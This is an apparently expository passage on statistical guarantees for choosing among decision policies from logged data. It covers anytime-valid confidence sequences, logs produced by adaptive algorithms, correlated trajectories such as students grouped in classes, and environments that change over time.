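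Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses confidence sequences to choose among m policies in one-step problems. Each record gives a doubly robust estimate of each policy's value. The model may be wrong, but it must come from earlier records only, and a cap on its predictions prevents the estimates from falling far below zero. With the cap at zero, each estimate is simply the weighted reward, and the lower bound after t records is the average of these estimates minus a margin whose main term is

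√( 2.13 × ℓ × Q ) / t, where ℓ = 2 ln(ln Q + 1) + ln(1.65/δ)

Q is the sum of the squared deviations of each estimate from the average of the earlier ones. Some smaller terms shrink faster. Reflecting the rewards gives an upper bound.

This main term resembles the one in the empirical Bernstein inequality, with ℓ in place of ln(2/δ). Allowing unlimited checking makes it wider than its fixed-size counterpart, by a percentage that grows very slowly with the number of trajectories. For π1 in the two-action example at T = 1, with no reward model, it is about 46% wider after 1,000 trajectories and about 59% wider after a million.

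Molitor gives each policy an interval with an error level of δ/m and eliminates a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure never eliminates the best policy, however often the staff look. (Eliminating the best policy requires its upper bound or some other policy's lower bound to fail. These are only m events, so the δ/m could apply to each bound separately instead of to both together.) The procedure stops when one policy remains. If the best policy leads the second best by Δ, this takes on the order of

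( ln m + ln ln(1/Δ) ) / Δ²

records, provided that the importance weights do not become more and more variable.

In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared this procedure with studies whose fixed size was just large enough to find the best policy 90% of the time at an assumed gap. If the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, the procedure used about 20% fewer records on average. If it was two to three times larger, the saving was 60% to 80%. The procedure saves records by stopping early when the fixed size is larger than necessary. It has less advantage over a study of the right size, because the intervals of a confidence sequence are wider than those computed for a fixed size.

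Molitor also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared eight ways of reducing the spread of misinformation, including a control. The procedure eliminated two policies, video training and a set of tips from the fact-checking organisation AfricaCheck, after about 1,000 users. It eliminated three more after about 4,000, 11,000 and 13,000 users, the last of them the control. The remaining three were a reminder to consider accuracy, a pledge and a set of tips from Facebook. The original study had named the reminder and the Facebook tips as the most effective. The procedure could not rule out the pledge, so it never reached a single choice, but it showed early on which policies to drop.

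A confidence sequence's guarantee does not cover a policy tested on the same records the staff used to come up with it. If they build a new policy from the first 5,000 records, they can test it only on later ones.

### Logs from a policy that learns

The experiment in Kenya and Nigeria used an adaptive behaviour policy, which gave promising interventions to more people as results came in. Each action depended on earlier results, so the records are not independent and simple averages of them are biased. For example, if an intervention does badly at first by chance, the algorithm stops using it, and its average stays too low.

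The safe rule's guarantee can still hold when the logging algorithm changes its probabilities in response to earlier data. Hoeffding's proof also works if each difference Dᵢ has expectation V1 − V2 given everything that came before, which is true as long as each weight uses the probabilities in force at the time. The range ω must then cover the smallest probabilities the algorithm might ever use. Molitor's method works for the same reason, but it excludes algorithms that give some of the candidates' actions a probability of zero.

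The shrinking probabilities are the greater difficulty. Suppose that in a one-step problem the probability of a neglected action falls as t⁻ᶜ, where t is the number of people so far. The action's weight can then grow as tᶜ, and a margin based on the range shrinks only if c is below ½. The variance of the weighted returns grows no faster than tᶜ, so a margin based on the variance can shrink for any c below 1.

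*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a confidence interval, for every c below 1, for how much better the best policy in some class is than a fixed baseline. The method learns a policy from the records so far, uses importance weights to score it against the baseline on the next person, and then adds that person to the training data. Every record is used for testing before training, so no part of the log has to be set aside. The interval relies on a normal approximation for large samples, so it does not give the safe rule's exact guarantee. In a job-assistance experiment in Jordan, the method's estimates were generally more cautious than the original ones, but they confirmed that Syrian refugees benefited from personalised assistance.

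### Dependent trajectories

Students in the same class share a teacher and help each other, so their results are correlated even if the tutor treats each of them separately. A log of 1,000 students in 40 classes contains less information than a log of 1,000 students whose results are independent. If the correlation between the differences of two classmates is 0.1, the variance of D̄ is 3.4 times what it would be without it. The estimate is still unbiased, but the margin may be too narrow, in which case the rule chooses too often and errs more than it should.

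The safe remedy is for the staff to treat each class as one observation, averaging the differences within it and applying Hoeffding's inequality with n = 40. If the classes are of equal size, the guarantee then holds even when outcomes within a class depend on one another, but the margin is five times as wide. Students who appear in the log more than once can be handled the same way, by averaging each student's differences into one observation.

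### Changing environments

A guarantee based on past data assumes that the people who arrive, the rewards and the effects of actions will follow the same probabilities in the future as in the log. Thomas and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes, and note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption fails. Molitor adds that the population may change and that an intervention may lose its effect as people get used to it.

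Hoeffding's inequality allows trajectories to have different distributions. If the policies' values drifted during the logging period, D̄ still estimates the average gap over that period, and its margin is still valid. However, that average may differ from the current gap. If π1 was better by 0.2 in the first four semesters and is now worse by 0.1, a large log of six semesters will favour π1. The direction of such an error is unpredictable.

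Using only recent data reduces the problem but widens the margin, by 41% if the older half of the log is dropped. Alternatively, the staff can assume that the present gap differs from the average in the log by at most c, and return a policy only if the estimates differ by more than β + c. In the two-action example at T = 1 with 1,000 trajectories, the margin is 0.103 and the expected difference is 0.2, so c can be up to about 0.1 before the rule returns no policy for most logs. Collecting more data shrinks β but not c. If the gap could have changed by more than 0.2, a log from the old period would usually not be enough to choose π1, however large it was.
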